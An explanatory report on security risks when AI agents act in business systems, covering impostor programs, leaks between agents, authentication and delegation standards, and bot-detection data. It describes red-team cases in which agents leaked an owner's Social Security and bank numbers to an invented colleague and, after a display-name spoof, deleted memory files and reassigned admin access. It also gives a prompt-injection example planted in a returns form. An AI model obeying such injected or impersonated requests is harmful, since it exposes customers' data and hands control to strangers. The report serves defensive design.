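# Impostor software and data leaks between AI agents in business systems

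## AI agents in business systems and the two mistakes they make

An AI agent is software in which a language model plans and takes actions through tools, over several steps, on someone else's behalf. Businesses use AI agents to answer customers, process claims, search internal records and write code, and some agents now pass work to other agents. An agent, or the system around it, may mistakenly accept malicious software as a customer or colleague. An agent may also pass confidential data, such as a salary, to an agent or person with no right to it. Businesses made similar mistakes long before language models existed, such as believing fraudsters who posed as customers or emailing the wrong spreadsheet. But a language model now often handles requests that used to go through a login form, a database rule or an experienced employee.

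### What an agent is and for whom it acts

A language model on its own only produces text. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes two layers of software that make a model into an agent. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources commissioned the study from Gradient Institute, a research organisation. The first layer, the harness, turns the model's output into actions and feeds the results back to the model. The second, the scaffold, supplies tools, memory and access to other services. Together they run a loop in which the agent plans a step, takes it, observes the outcome and then plans the next.

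Suppose a shopper tells a shop that a kettle arrived broken. The model produces a request to look up the order. The harness runs the query on the order database and adds the result to the model's context, the text the model works from. The model then produces a request for a refund, and the harness pays it or holds it for a person to approve. A program that calls a language model once to sort incoming emails has no such loop, and Reid and colleagues do not count it as an agent.

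Tools make mistakes more serious, because a chatbot can only give a wrong answer, while an agent with a refund tool can pay out money. Memory, the notes an agent keeps between sessions, makes mistakes last. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran agents for two weeks on OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework, while twenty researchers tried to break them. OpenClaw keeps an agent's operating instructions and memory in ordinary text files that the agent can edit. A stranger who persuades an agent to write something in these files today can therefore affect what it does next week.

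Agents also pass tasks, with the accompanying information, to one another. These handoffs often use internal channels that the end user does not see, such as messages or shared memory. In some customer-service systems, a router agent sends each query to a specialist agent with the full original context. Reid and colleagues point out that this leaves little room for misunderstanding. The specialist also receives everything the customer typed, whether the task needs it or not.

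An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Its counterparty is the person, other agent or ordinary program it is dealing with.

### A retailer with three agents

A retailer might run three agents. Its customer-service agent deals with shoppers and their AI agents, and can look up orders, change delivery addresses and issue small refunds. Its HR agent answers managers' questions and can read individual salaries. Its budget agent prepares monthly forecasts for the finance team and needs only payroll totals.

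Some of this is already common, and some is slightly ahead of current practice. Reid and colleagues consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and start-ups for a snapshot of practice in mid-2026. Consumers' agents had begun to use customer-facing services. They found no organisation deliberately connecting agents across several business functions, although different employees' agents could already interact through shared documents and calendars. Businesses have an obvious reason to link the HR agent to the budget agent, but most have not done so yet.

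Now a program contacts the customer-service agent. It presents itself as the shopping assistant of a customer named Maria, explains that Maria has moved, and asks for her parcel to go to a new address. The agent changes the address. The program belongs to a thief. It is an impostor: a person or program that others accept as someone it is not. The retailer's error was not that it dealt with software, because Maria's real assistant would also be software and might send the same message word for word. (Software can also sign in under the name of a well-known AI agent, which makes the name itself poor evidence.)

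The other mistake is a leak, in which information reaches a recipient who is not authorised to have it. This can happen without an impostor. Suppose the budget agent asks the HR agent for the warehouse's November payroll, and the HR agent replies that the total is $212,000, up $8,000 on October because the new operations manager earns $96,000 a year. The reply is accurate, and the explanation is useful to a forecaster, but the budget agent is not authorised to have the manager's salary. It may well copy the sentence into a report that the whole finance team reads.

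A retailer that checked only whether the forecast was right would never notice the leak. Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026), the two countries' AI safety institutes, recommend scoring capability and safety separately for this reason. An agent can complete its task and still share unnecessary data with an unintended audience, and an agent that fails may look safe only because it produced nothing to leak.

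### Who is asking and who may know

The stolen parcel resulted from a failure of authentication, which is establishing who the other party is. Maria's bank authenticates her when it texts her a code and she types it in. The leaked salary resulted from a failure of authorisation, which is establishing what an identified party may do or see. Once authenticated, Maria may see her own orders but not her neighbour's. The retailer's HR agent identified the budget agent correctly but was wrong about what that agent was entitled to receive.

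Agents add a complication because they act on someone else's authority. In delegation, a principal grants an agent limited authority, with a scope and an expiry. For example, Maria might let her assistant spend up to $50 at the retailer until Sunday. If a program proves that it is Maria's assistant, the retailer still needs to see the terms of the grant to know whether the program may redirect her parcels.

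Two older rules from security practice limit the damage when a check fails. Need-to-know means that a party receives only the information its task requires, so the budget agent should get $212,000 and no names. Least privilege means that a program holds only the permissions its task requires, so the customer-service agent should have no login to the salary database. The two rules are easy to confuse, but the retailer's case shows why the difference matters. The HR agent must read salaries to do its job, so least privilege, applied to its job as a whole, still gives it access to the data that leaked. Only a need-to-know rule at the handoff would have kept the manager's pay out of the reply.

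The first mistake can cause the second. If the HR agent accepts an impostor as the finance director, it may apply a sound rule (the finance director may see salaries) to the wrong party. Shapira and colleagues produced a similar leak. They put an agent in charge of a fictional owner's mailbox and planted personal details in the emails. A researcher then introduced himself to the agent, mentioned the owner by name, described an invented project with a pressing deadline, and asked for a list of recent emails and then for their contents. The agent returned the owner's Social Security number and bank account number unredacted, although it refused a direct request for the Social Security number. The researcher only had to invent a working relationship with the owner, not pose as the owner. The experiment shows that such leaks can happen but not how often, because the team was looking for single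 counterexamples in an early-stage system with no restrictions on tool use.

Attackers have two further routes. Prompt injection means placing text in material an agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. For example, a shopper might write in the comments box of a returns form that the agent should email the last fifty customers' addresses to a certain account. A confused deputy is a program that is tricked into using its legitimate permissions for someone who lacks them. An impostor with no access to personnel records might get the customer-service agent to ask the HR agent for a manager's salary, and the HR agent would answer what looks like an internal request.

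HashiCorp's *Before you build agentic AI, understand the confused deputy problem*, a software vendor's blog post, links the danger to chains in which each agent uses its own permissions instead of the requesting user's. It suggests passing the user's permissions down the chain. The salary query would then reach the personnel database with a shopper's permissions, and the database would return nothing.

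### Why a language model is a weak judge of both

Leaving these decisions to the agent, with an instruction such as "give salary data only to authorised staff", is risky because of how the instruction reaches the model. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explains the problem in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (NCSC, December 2025) by comparing it with an older attack. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which ensure that the database engine can never interpret the form's contents as a command. This works because a database treats commands and data as different kinds of thing.

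A language model does not reliably separate instructions from data. The retailer's instructions, the shopper's message and the result of a database query all reach the model as one sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words), from which it predicts the next token. Developers can train models to give priority to instructions, or mark off the parts of the text that are only data, and both make an attack harder. David C thinks these measures may never separate the two as parameterised queries do, and that a language model is best seen as an "inherently confusable deputy". This is an expert's judgement and has not been proved, but it would be rash to build a payroll system that is safe only if the judgement is wrong.

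An agent also receives claims about identity as text, and the sentence "I am the finance director" consists of the same tokens whoever types it. A password check compares a secret with a stored record and accepts or rejects it, whereas a model's response depends on everything else in its context. Shapira and colleagues saw this effect when a researcher changed his display name on the chat service Discord to that of an agent's owner. In the channel where the agent had already turned him away, it refused again because his permanent Discord user ID had not changed. In a new private channel, without that history in its context, the same agent accepted the name and followed orders to delete its own memory files and reassign administrative access. The agent was able to check the user ID, but nothing in the system forced it to.

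Training makes these mistakes more likely. According to Reid and colleagues, developers train most language models for conversation with a single user, so the models have no reliable way to track who may see what, and current models systematically fail tests of access control with several users. Developers also generally don't train models to question the authority of whoever sends a prompt. When another agent's message arrives where a user's request would normally be, the model tends to treat it as authorized.

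The alternative is to put the decision in ordinary software outside the model. David C passes on a simple rule from an online exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, which is that while a model processes text from some party, its privileges drop to those of that party. An agent reading a stranger's email could then do only what the retailer would let the stranger do. If the rule also applied between colleagues, the HR agent would have been able to read only payroll totals while answering the budget agent, and could not have included the operations manager's salary in its reply. The rule makes agents less convenient, since much of their appeal is that they can read something from outside and act on it with inside access. David C accepts that some systems which cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be poor uses for a language model.

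### Three governance settings

Who governs the other agents determines how many of these rules the retailer can impose. Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings by the minimum common governance that binds any two agents in an interaction. Their framework helps sort deployments and find out who can act. They suggest some possible controls for each setting without prescribing any.

In singular governance, one organisation governs every agent, as the retailer does with its HR and budget agents. The retailer can impose whatever rules it likes on them. It can set each agent's permissions, log every handoff, and require payroll answers to use a fixed format with a field for the total and none for a name. This holds even if the retailer rents an agent from a vendor, because Reid and colleagues treat the retailer and vendor as jointly deploying one agent. But they also allow a division or even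 a team to count as an organisation, so if HR and finance each run their own agents under their own rules, the retailer's internal systems are closer to the next setting.

In federated governance, several organisations deploy agents under rules they have agreed or that a platform has set. Examples include a marketplace and the retailer's own service for signed-in customers who have accepted its terms of use and can be relied on to keep to them. The retailer still controls its own agents but cannot inspect or reconfigure anyone else's. Some controls therefore have to come from the shared framework, such as a common identity system, common message formats and a procedure for disputes. Even a common format may not be enough, because two companies can attach different meanings to a field labelled "authorised". Once data has passed to another company, the retailer cannot recall it on its own authority.

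In open environments, no common authority vouches for the parties. An unauthenticated visitor to the retailer's website may be a person, a person's agent or a thief's program. The retailer cannot compel a visitor's agent to carry credentials, and voluntary identity standards cover only those who adopt them, so the retailer can control only its own systems. Reid and colleagues advise treating every counterparty as potentially hostile and giving a customer-service agent few tools, narrow tasks and tight limits. These restrictions make the agent safer but less useful to honest shoppers.

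A business can easily misjudge which setting it is in. The retailer built its customer-service agent for human shoppers, so every agent in the system seems to be its own. But when a shopper uses an AI browser, the system also contains an agent that the retailer does not control. A separate entrance for agents would not fully solve this, since an undeclared agent can use the human one. The customer-service agent is then exposed to an open environment and, if it can message the HR agent, also connected to the retailer's internal network. Text from an anonymous visitor can reach the HR agent through that link and look like a request from a colleague. The retailer cannot control the visitor's software, but it can restrict or remove the link between its own agents.

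## Telling a customer's agent from malicious software

A retailer's website has to distinguish four kinds of visitor. Some are people browsing for themselves. Some are customers' agents that identify themselves, usually by sending the agent's name with each request. Others are customers' agents that look just like an ordinary browser. The rest are malicious programs, some of which send the name of a well-known agent so that the site will let them in.

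For two decades, websites applied a simpler test. Their defences classed each session (one visitor's continuous use of the site) as human or machine, and blocked or challenged the machines. This test does not distinguish Maria's shopping assistant, a machine acting for a genuine customer, from malicious software. Worley (2026) writes in *The Bot-or-Human Question Has Stopped Working* that genuine shoppers who use agents now increasingly trigger these defences.

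Agents can visit a business's website without the business ever deciding to accept them. In *Population Two Arrives*, Gosschalk describes asking Muse, a personal agent that Meta released in the United States in September 2026, to book a flight with United Airlines. Muse had no direct connection to United, so it opened a web browser, signed in with Gosschalk's stored credentials and booked the flight. Gosschalk, who runs the bot-defence company Arkose Labs, expects agents like Muse to identify themselves only where it helps them. They may do so at a checkout, where being recognised may get a payment through, but not at a login page, where it may get them blocked. The label a business gives an agent on one page may therefore be wrong on the next.

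### The Cequence and Arkose figures

Over one week in October 2026, attackers posing as a widely used consumer agent tried stolen pairs of usernames and passwords in bulk on an online marketplace, a technique called credential stuffing. They made 414,210 visits, all of which went to the sign-in page and returned an error. That was about one and a half times the number of genuine agent visits that the security firm Cequence counted across five industries that week. *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports the case from Cequence's data.

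Cequence found the opposite disguise at a large telecom carrier, where a personal agent consistently presented itself as an ordinary desktop browser. A large consumer platform released the agent in September, and a day later an unfamiliar kind of automated traffic began to reach the carrier's sites. Within three weeks the traffic grew from roughly 100 requests a day to between 19,000 and 32,000. The agent signed in, completed multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity, such as a texted code), reviewed bills and put devices in shopping baskets.

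A browser update revealed that the suspicious traffic to the carrier was automated. The carrier's customers took about two weeks to adopt the new version, because people update their computers at different times. The share of the suspicious traffic on that version went from almost nothing to around 98% in about 48 hours, which suggests a single operator updating a fleet of browsers in the cloud. No single session would have revealed this pattern, and the pattern didn't show whether the traffic was malicious. Cequence scored more than 270,000 of the agent's transactions as automated but not malicious, and the traffic continued under monitoring.

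In Arkose's data for July to September 2026, 97.7% of legitimate agent sessions carried no verified identity (Lagonsin, 2026, *AI agents surge on protected transactions, Arkose says*). A site that admitted only agents with a verified identity would have turned away nearly all the legitimate ones. The agents in those sessions were not necessarily disguised, since an agent may give its true name without offering any way to verify it.

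Cequence and Arkose both sell bot defences, so they benefit when businesses worry about this problem. Cequence launched a product for identifying and controlling agents along with its findings on Muse (Lagonsin, 2026, *Meta's Muse AI agent seen in half of customer traffic*). Arkose had announced a similar product in June (Arkose Labs, *Arkose Agent Trust Manager Helps Companies Accelerate Revenue*).

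Each firm also counted only its own customers' traffic, and companies that buy bot defences may attract more attacks than others. Arkose drew on live traffic at banking, gaming, technology and travel sites. Cequence's marketplace figure comes from one site in one week, and its findings on Muse come from about three weeks of traffic at firms in finance, retail, travel, software and other sectors. The firms also decided for themselves which sessions were genuine, so an attack that Arkose failed to recognise could have counted as a legitimate session. The marketplace case depends less on such judgements, because 414,210 failed visits to a sign-in page are hard to explain innocently.

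### What the available signals show

The weakest signal is the declared name. A browser or other program sends its name as a line of text called the user-agent string, and any program can send any name. Many sites still admit known crawlers (programs that collect web pages) on the name alone, IT Brief reports, citing findings by DataDome, another bot-defence vendor. *Hackers Impersonate 32 AI Bots to Hunt for Exposed Credentials* (Ahmed, 2026) describes a single scanner that used the names of 32 AI bots while it searched websites for passwords and private keys.

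An attacker can gain more by copying a shopping agent's name than a crawler's, because a shopping agent must submit forms as well as read pages. TechRadar's *Major AI agents are being spoofed* reports research by the security firm Radware on malicious bots that copy the agents of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for this reason. Cryptographic signatures make a name much harder to fake, but only if the agent's operator adopts them.

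A site can check whether an agent's declared name matches its network address. Operators of declared agents often publish the addresses their software uses, and Cequence (2026) calls the combination of name and address the recommended standard for recognising good bots. The check catches a program that has merely copied a name, but it can fail when an attacker works through a trusted service. One scraper, a program that copies a site's content in bulk, used Google Translate this way. Cequence's researchers noticed it only through its unusual behaviour and subtle differences from normal translation traffic.

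When an agent doesn't declare itself, a site has no published list to check its address against. Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026), in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, had six agents visit test websites. Agents on a user's own computer had that user's address. Cloud agents connected from data centres, which many sites distrust, or from addresses that looked like home connections. A rule against data centres would block some honest agents and miss malicious programs on home connections. It could also block people whose traffic passes through the same networks as agents. Gosschalk saw some of Muse's traffic arrive through Fastly, which carries an enormous volume of ordinary web traffic.

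A browser fingerprint is a set of technical details, such as screen size, fonts and time zone, that a script on the page collects. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) tested how well fingerprints separate agents from people and from one another. It ran seven agents about 1,000 times each on a test website and asked 56 students to do the same tasks: booking a flight, shopping and posting in a forum. A classifier that used only fingerprints reached an F1 score of about 0.8, where 1 is perfect and both missed cases and false alarms lower the score. Three of the agents produced identical fingerprints on the same type of computer, because a fingerprint largely describes the machine. The students used their own computers, so the test can't show how often an agent on Maria's laptop would have the same fingerprint as Maria.

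Fayolle and colleagues did better by combining browser details with information from the network connection. They could tell all six agents from people and from each other, and trying to disguise an agent often made it easier to spot. But the human visits they compared against came from only two of the team's laptops.

Fingerprints can also make a customer look like a thief. Gosschalk describes someone who has signed in from the same phone for five years and then starts using a cloud agent. The login now comes from an unfamiliar machine in an unfamiliar place, as it might in an account takeover. Some agents leave no browser fingerprint. In June, Cequence (2026) described agents that send requests directly, without a browser, so a fingerprinting script on the page never runs.

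Behaviour within a session is more revealing. When Wang and colleagues trained their classifier on typing, scrolling and mouse movements, its F1 score rose above 0.999. It detected all seven agents, while bot detection from Cloudflare, a large web-security company, detected only one. This was a small laboratory test, and agents may come to behave more like people. Akamai, another web-security company, found that agents tend to go straight to their target, with pauses of two to three seconds between mouse activity. Some people behave similarly, and most of those Akamai's model wrongly flagged had opened a page, clicked one link and left.

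Typing and mouse movements help a site detect agents, but they are little help in judging whether an agent is malicious. The sequence of pages an agent visits is a better guide to its purpose. Cequence gives the example of an agent that usually checks order status but starts collecting prices and stock levels across the whole catalogue. That looks like scraping, though a customer might have asked for a broad price comparison. An attacker can also have an agent view a few ordinary pages before the sign-in page to disguise its purpose.

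At the marketplace, the failure rate was the clearest sign of an attack. A visitor that only tries to sign in and always fails is almost certainly testing passwords, whatever name it sends. But a genuine agent with an outdated password will also fail repeatedly, and an agent the site has already blocked will fail on every later request. Attackers can make the pattern less obvious by spreading attempts over many addresses. Some impostors get past sign-in with a working password and may not fail at all.

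A large count of blocked requests can be hard to interpret. Pogorelec reports that behavioural analysis stopped 3.51 million unauthorised login attempts at a global consumer brand in 31 days, and that about 82% of this traffic scored too low to trigger conventional bot detection. In Cequence's account, real users were behind the requests, which came through home-automation platforms, AI assistants and custom developer tools. The brand may have had good reason to block the requests, but not all of them were attempts at theft.

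### Why most of the blocked sessions may be genuine

A detector can be accurate and still block more customers than attackers. Suppose, for illustration, that the retailer receives 10,000 agent sessions, of which 2% are malicious. Its detector catches 95% of the malicious sessions and wrongly flags 3% of the genuine ones. If the retailer blocks every flagged session, it blocks 190 malicious sessions and 294 genuine ones.

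| | Malicious | Genuine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 190 | 294 | 484 |
| Admitted | 10 | 9,506 | 9,516 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Only 190 of the 484 blocked sessions (39%) are malicious. Genuine sessions outnumber malicious ones 49 to 1, so wrongly flagging even a small share of the genuine ones produces many false alarms. If p is the malicious share of all sessions, s the share of malicious sessions the detector catches, and f the share of genuine sessions it wrongly flags, the malicious share of blocked sessions is ps / (ps + (1 − p)f).

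If the detector caught all 200 attackers, the malicious share of blocked sessions would rise only from 39% to 40%. Cutting false alarms from 3% to 0.2% of genuine sessions would raise that share to 91%. A buyer should therefore ask a vendor for its false-alarm rate on genuine agents, as well as how many attacks it catches.

The result also depends heavily on the 2% share of malicious sessions. TechIntelPro reports that the highest impersonation rate DataDome found was nearly 2.4%, for requests using the name of the crawler PerplexityBot. Arkose classed only 77.4% of agent sessions as legitimate. If all the others were malicious, about 90% of the sessions that the same detector blocked would be malicious. The share can also vary from page to page. At the marketplace's sign-in page, every visit under the agent's name belonged to the attack, so blocking that name there would have blocked no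 genuine visits that week.

The false-alarm rate for one agent can also be much higher than an average of 3%. Arkose found that 96.8% of sessions from Instinct, an invitation-only personal agent, looked medium or high risk because Instinct used techniques common among attackers, but it linked none of those sessions to an attack. A detector that blocked sessions for using these techniques could shut out almost all Instinct users and still have a low overall false-alarm rate.

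### Three ways to handle agents

The retailer could try to block all agents. In the example, a perfect block would stop all 200 malicious sessions without the retailer having to judge anyone's intentions. This may suit a business that has little to gain from agents and a lot to lose from one bad transaction. But a perfect block would also turn away 9,800 genuine sessions, and no real block would be perfect. The easiest agents to block are those that announce themselves, so the policy would give other agents a reason to stay silent, as Gosschalk points out.

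The amount of business the retailer would lose is harder to estimate. Adobe (2026) found that shoppers who reached retail sites through AI tools were 54% more likely to buy than other visitors, but these shoppers were people, and their behaviour may not predict what agents will do. Cequence saw only a small share of Muse's shopping sessions end in a purchase, though some of the others may have helped a customer choose.

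Blocking only the flagged sessions is cheaper. It stops 190 of the 200 attackers without delaying the 9,506 genuine sessions that pass, and no one has to review each case. This can be a good policy even though only 39% of the flagged sessions are attacks. Compared with admitting everyone, it prevents 190 attacks but loses 294 genuine sessions, so it saves money if the average attack costs the retailer more than about one and a half times as much as a lost session. A fraudulent order for a television easily costs that much, but a program that copies a few prices may not.

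This policy is weak because it treats every flag as a reason to refuse service. A blocked customer may never learn that the site stopped their agent, and may conclude that the shop doesn't work. The ten attackers the detector misses face no further check.

The retailer could instead admit agents and add checks where a mistake could do serious harm, such as at payments and account changes. In a Cequence sample of 281,627 agent visits, 85% only read pages or compared products, and about one in seven went on to book, buy, sign in or manage an account. At that rate, no more than about 1,400 of the retailer's 10,000 sessions would face an extra check, which a genuine customer could pass by approving the action. The ten attackers the detector missed would also face the check if they tried to pay or change an account.

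Under this policy, when the thief's program asked to redirect Maria's parcel, the retailer's software could have held the change until she approved it on a phone already registered to her account. The software would not have had to decide whether the program was genuine.

The check has to reach the customer, not just the agent. Muse completed multi-factor authentication for its users at financial institutions, so a code the agent can read is weak evidence of what the customer wants. Cequence's product can ask account holders to confirm sensitive changes on their own devices. This may still fail with an agent like Instinct, whose makers trained it to use a phone as a person does. Delegated permissions, which state in advance what an agent may do, could reduce the number of these requests.

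Checks at payment also come too late to stop some abuse. Credential stuffing happens at the sign-in page, and scrapers may never sign in or check out, so the retailer still needs to limit repeated sign-in attempts and bulk page requests. One travel company in Cequence's study took this approach, blocking nearly one in five of Muse's requests.

For a retailer that wants agents' business, admitting them with checks is the best default of the three. The retailer's safety then depends less on guessing who is behind a session, and many false alarms cause only a short delay. Blocking still makes sense for a visitor that goes only to the sign-in page and fails to sign in thousands of times.

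## Checking who sent an agent and what it may do

A retailer that accepts agents can ask Maria to approve every payment and address change on her phone. This is safe, but she uses an assistant partly to avoid these interruptions. She could instead give the assistant permission in advance, in a form the retailer can check. The retailer would then contact her only about requests that go beyond that permission.

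*Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for leaders of public services and established businesses, recommends that before any action with serious consequences, a business check who sent the request, what the customer allowed, and whether the action falls within the business's own limits. If the request passes all three checks, the business acts and issues a receipt; otherwise, it refuses and gives a reason.

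Establishing who sent an agent and what it may do takes four steps. First, the agent proves that it holds a key. Second, the key identifies the operator, the company that runs the agent. Third, the operator shows which customer the agent is acting for. Fourth, the customer's permission sets a scope, a limit and an expiry. A thief may pass one step but not the next, so a business needs to know what each step proves.

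### From a key to an operator

A digital signature uses a pair of keys. An agent's operator keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. Software that holds the private key can sign a message, and anyone with the public key can check the signature but cannot forge one. A malicious program that copies an agent's name would therefore still have to steal the private key to sign a new message as that agent.

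Web Bot Auth applies this to websites. A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, is writing it. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) is the core specification. Each signed request carries the signature, a list of what the signature covers, its expiry time, and the web address where the operator publishes its public keys. The retailer fetches and stores the keys, then uses them to check the signature.

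A valid signature proves that someone with a key from that address signed the covered parts of the request. Meunier and Major state that it does not prove who runs the agent, that the agent is benign or that anyone authorised the request.

Even this limited proof fails if a retailer's software looks up keys by their ID alone. Suppose a thief publishes a key at their own address and sends a request correctly labelled with that address, so the retailer stores the key. The thief then signs another request with the same key but gives the address of a well-known shopping agent. The software finds the thief's key, accepts the signature and credits the request to the well-known agent. That agent's operator cannot notice or stop this, because the retailer never contacts the agent's address. Meunier and Major therefore require sites to look up each key together with the address it came from.

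The address only partly identifies the operator. If the keys are at a reserved location on a domain such as example.com, the retailer knows that whoever controls the domain is responsible for them, but not who that is. A thief can register a domain with a reassuring name and sign every request correctly. A related proposal, IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), describes a card on which an operator can list its identity, its purpose and how many requests to expect. The operator fills in the card itself, so the information is reliable only if the operator is honest.

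The retailer therefore still has to decide which operators to trust, perhaps based on contracts or past dealings. Signatures make that decision harder to exploit, because an impostor can't just use a trusted operator's name. They also let the retailer recognise an operator it has dealt with before, even if the operator has changed its keys.

Web Bot Auth was in use but unfinished in late 2026. Cloudflare already checks its signatures, according to the explainer *web-bot-auth*. The working group's charter, on IETF's *Web Bot Auth* page, set an April 2026 date for submitting the main specifications for approval, but Meunier and Major's text was still a working draft in September. The group had started slowly, and slides in IETF's *WebBotAuth Charter* show that members had no shared view of the scope at the first meeting.

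### From an operator to a customer

An operator may run agents for millions of people, and its signature alone doesn't show which of them an agent is acting for. The Web Bot Auth charter deliberately excludes authentication of the end user, and the specification doesn't define delegation.

Adding more signatures to a request doesn't prove that one signer authorised another to act. Meunier and Major give the example of Alice, whose agent works through a remote browser. Both the agent and the browser sign the request. The browser's signature shows that the browser forwarded a request carrying the agent's signature, but not that the agent authorised the browser to act.

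This step usually uses OAuth, a standard from 2012 that gives software limited access to an account. Maria's assistant sends her to the retailer's own sign-in page, where she signs in, reviews the access the assistant is requesting and approves it. The retailer then issues the assistant an access token, a string of characters that it sends with each later request. The token is linked to Maria's account, the scope of access she approved and usually an expiry time. The assistant never receives her password, and she can cancel its access without changing the password.

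When an agent signs in with stored credentials, as Muse did at United Airlines, the business sees only that someone is using the customer's account. Loosemore advises treating a valid session as evidence of control over the account, not as proof that a person performed the action.

A token proves that someone who could sign in as Maria approved this access at some point, but not that she wants the order the agent is now placing. An ordinary token also works for anyone who copies it. An extension to OAuth called DPoP makes copied tokens harder to use by requiring the agent to prove, each time it uses the token, that it holds a particular key.

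OAuth has trouble with chains of agents too. Maria's assistant might hand the purchase to a specialist shopping agent, which calls a checkout agent. OAuth can represent one party acting for another, but NHIMG's *NIST AI agent identity standards are redefining enterprise governance* warns that identity, accountability and scope can fragment when the second agent calls a third. The retailer might then receive a valid token from the checkout agent with no reliable record of what Maria told her assistant. Until a standard covers this, the safest policy is for the retailer to accept only chains it has explicitly allowed.

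### Putting the limits in writing

A conventional OAuth scope is a short label such as "place orders", which cannot specify limits such as "one laptop, up to €900, until 18:00". A 2023 extension, Rich Authorization Requests, adds structured details such as an amount, but the agent and the retailer must first agree on what each field means.

Payment mandates serve the same purpose. A mandate is a signed record of what a customer has allowed, and any later change to it can be detected. PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce* describes the three mandates that Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) originally used: an intent mandate for the customer's request, a cart mandate for her approval of the final basket, and another for the payment.

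The design has since changed. According to *Agent Payments Protocol*, an unofficial guide, a checkout mandate now covers what the customer wants and on what conditions, and a payment mandate covers the amount, the means of payment and the timing. Each starts open and closes when the basket is final. Maria's open mandates would contain her €900 limit and her deadline. The closed ones would fix the model and the price, and the retailer could compare them with the open ones. The Paypers' *Google donates Agent Payments Protocol to FIDO Alliance* reports that version 0.2 also lets an agent buy while the customer is away, on instructions she authorised beforehand.

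A mandate proves that someone with Maria's signing key accepted certain terms, but not that she read them carefully or would like the result. AP2's website describes the problem of how a merchant can know that a request reflects the user's true intent and not an AI error. A mandate settles this only for the details its terms cover. If Maria forgot to specify the keyboard layout, an €890 laptop with the wrong one would pass every check.

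Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, announced in October 2025, uses the same kind of signature as Web Bot Auth and adds signed information about the agent's purpose, the customer and the payment to the web request. This helps a merchant recognise an approved agent and a returning customer at checkout. But the agent makes the signature, so the merchant still relies on the agent's operator to report accurately what the customer wanted.

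Payment mandates were not yet routine in late 2026. In *SoK*, a survey of security in commerce between agents, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found no widely adopted reference implementation of AP2 early in the year. In July the website-testing company Lumar rated adoption as "early pilots" on its *AP2* page. The FIDO Alliance (2026), an industry body that develops sign-in standards, said in April that it would develop specifications from AP2 and Mastercard's similar Verifiable Intent. Mastercard and Visa chair the alliance's payments group, according to agentpaymentsprotocol.eu. Their role makes a common format more likely, though not soon.

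Retail payments may also be the easy case, because a price limit is simple to write down and compare. An instruction such as "appeal this decision for me, but don't reveal my diagnosis" is harder, and Loosemore doubts whether the same approach will work for benefits, health or housing.

### When agents deal directly with other agents

Web Bot Auth is for websites that mainly serve people, so businesses whose agents exchange tasks directly need other protocols. In Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google introduced, each agent has an Agent Card, a machine-readable file that lists its abilities, role and identity. A retailer's agent can use the card to find a delivery company's agent and learn how to contact it. The card is a self-description, so it can't prove that the agent is honest or that anyone authorised a particular request. A2A relies on OAuth and short-lived tokens for authentication.

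With decentralised identifiers, no central company has to issue names. The holder creates an identifier linked to a public key and proves control of it by signing. The World Wide Web Consortium standardised these identifiers in 2022. They let a business recognise the same holder again, but a thief can create thousands of them, so someone the business trusts still has to vouch that an identifier belongs to a real company or customer.

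Louck, Stulman and Dvir (2025), in *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols*, compared A2A, CORAL and the Agent Communication Protocol (ACP) using a list of 14 kinds of vulnerability. They tested the official version of CORAL, a framework that uses decentralised identifiers and blockchain wallets, and an implementation of ACP built with ACP's software kit. They assessed A2A only from published literature.

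CORAL had a strong design, with good separation between sessions and validation of messages in transit, but the gateway through which agents connected failed at both authentication and authorisation. ACP's main weakness was that it made signatures on individual messages optional, which allowed attackers to tamper with messages and extract data in less strict configurations. The literature on A2A reported overly broad scopes and gaps in the handling of sensitive data.

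Louck and colleagues recommend combining CORAL's design with compulsory protection for every message. Their tests date from 2025, so developers may have since fixed the specific faults they found. Buyers can still use the findings to ask which protections are optional and whether anyone has tested the version the business will run.

### NIST's work on agent identity

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had no finished standard for agent identity in late 2026. In February, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) proposed a project to show how existing identity standards could apply to agents in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization*. They asked how organisations should identify, authenticate and control agents that act with limited human supervision (Biometric Update, *NIST concept paper explores identity and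 authorization controls for AI agents*).

NIST received more than 600 formal responses. A group within the OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops identity standards, warned that people and agents expect fine-grained results from identity systems that are still maturing. The listing for Galluzzo's November conference session, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026), still described the demonstration project as planned.

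In the meantime, NIST advises building on existing standards. It argues that many of the difficulties respondents raised have troubled identity systems for decades, and that returning to outdated practices to move faster would undermine the value of agents. Fisher (2026) opened a series of posts on the subject in August with *Back to the Future*, and Booth (2026) continued it in October with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*.

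In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines to help organisations avoid exposing tokens to attackers. *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026) reports that the guidelines cover how to issue, verify and revoke tokens. They are for US government agencies and their cloud providers, but a retailer that gives tokens to agents has to do the same three things.

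### One laptop, up to €900, until 18:00

Suppose Maria permits her assistant to buy one laptop for up to €900 until 18:00. At 17:20 the assistant asks a retailer for a €1,250 laptop and gives a delivery address that is new to her account. The signature is valid, the retailer trusts the operator, and Maria did give the permission, which covers the product and the time but not the price.

The price is €350 over the limit, which is enough to refuse the order. Maria's permission also doesn't mention a delivery address, and the retailer should not treat that omission as consent. Under its own rules, the retailer might deliver to addresses already on her account and hold orders to any other address until she approves it. If the retailer tells the assistant about both problems, the assistant can look for a cheaper laptop or ask Maria for a new permission.

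The comparison belongs in ordinary software, since a language model might accept a persuasive explanation of why this order is an exception.

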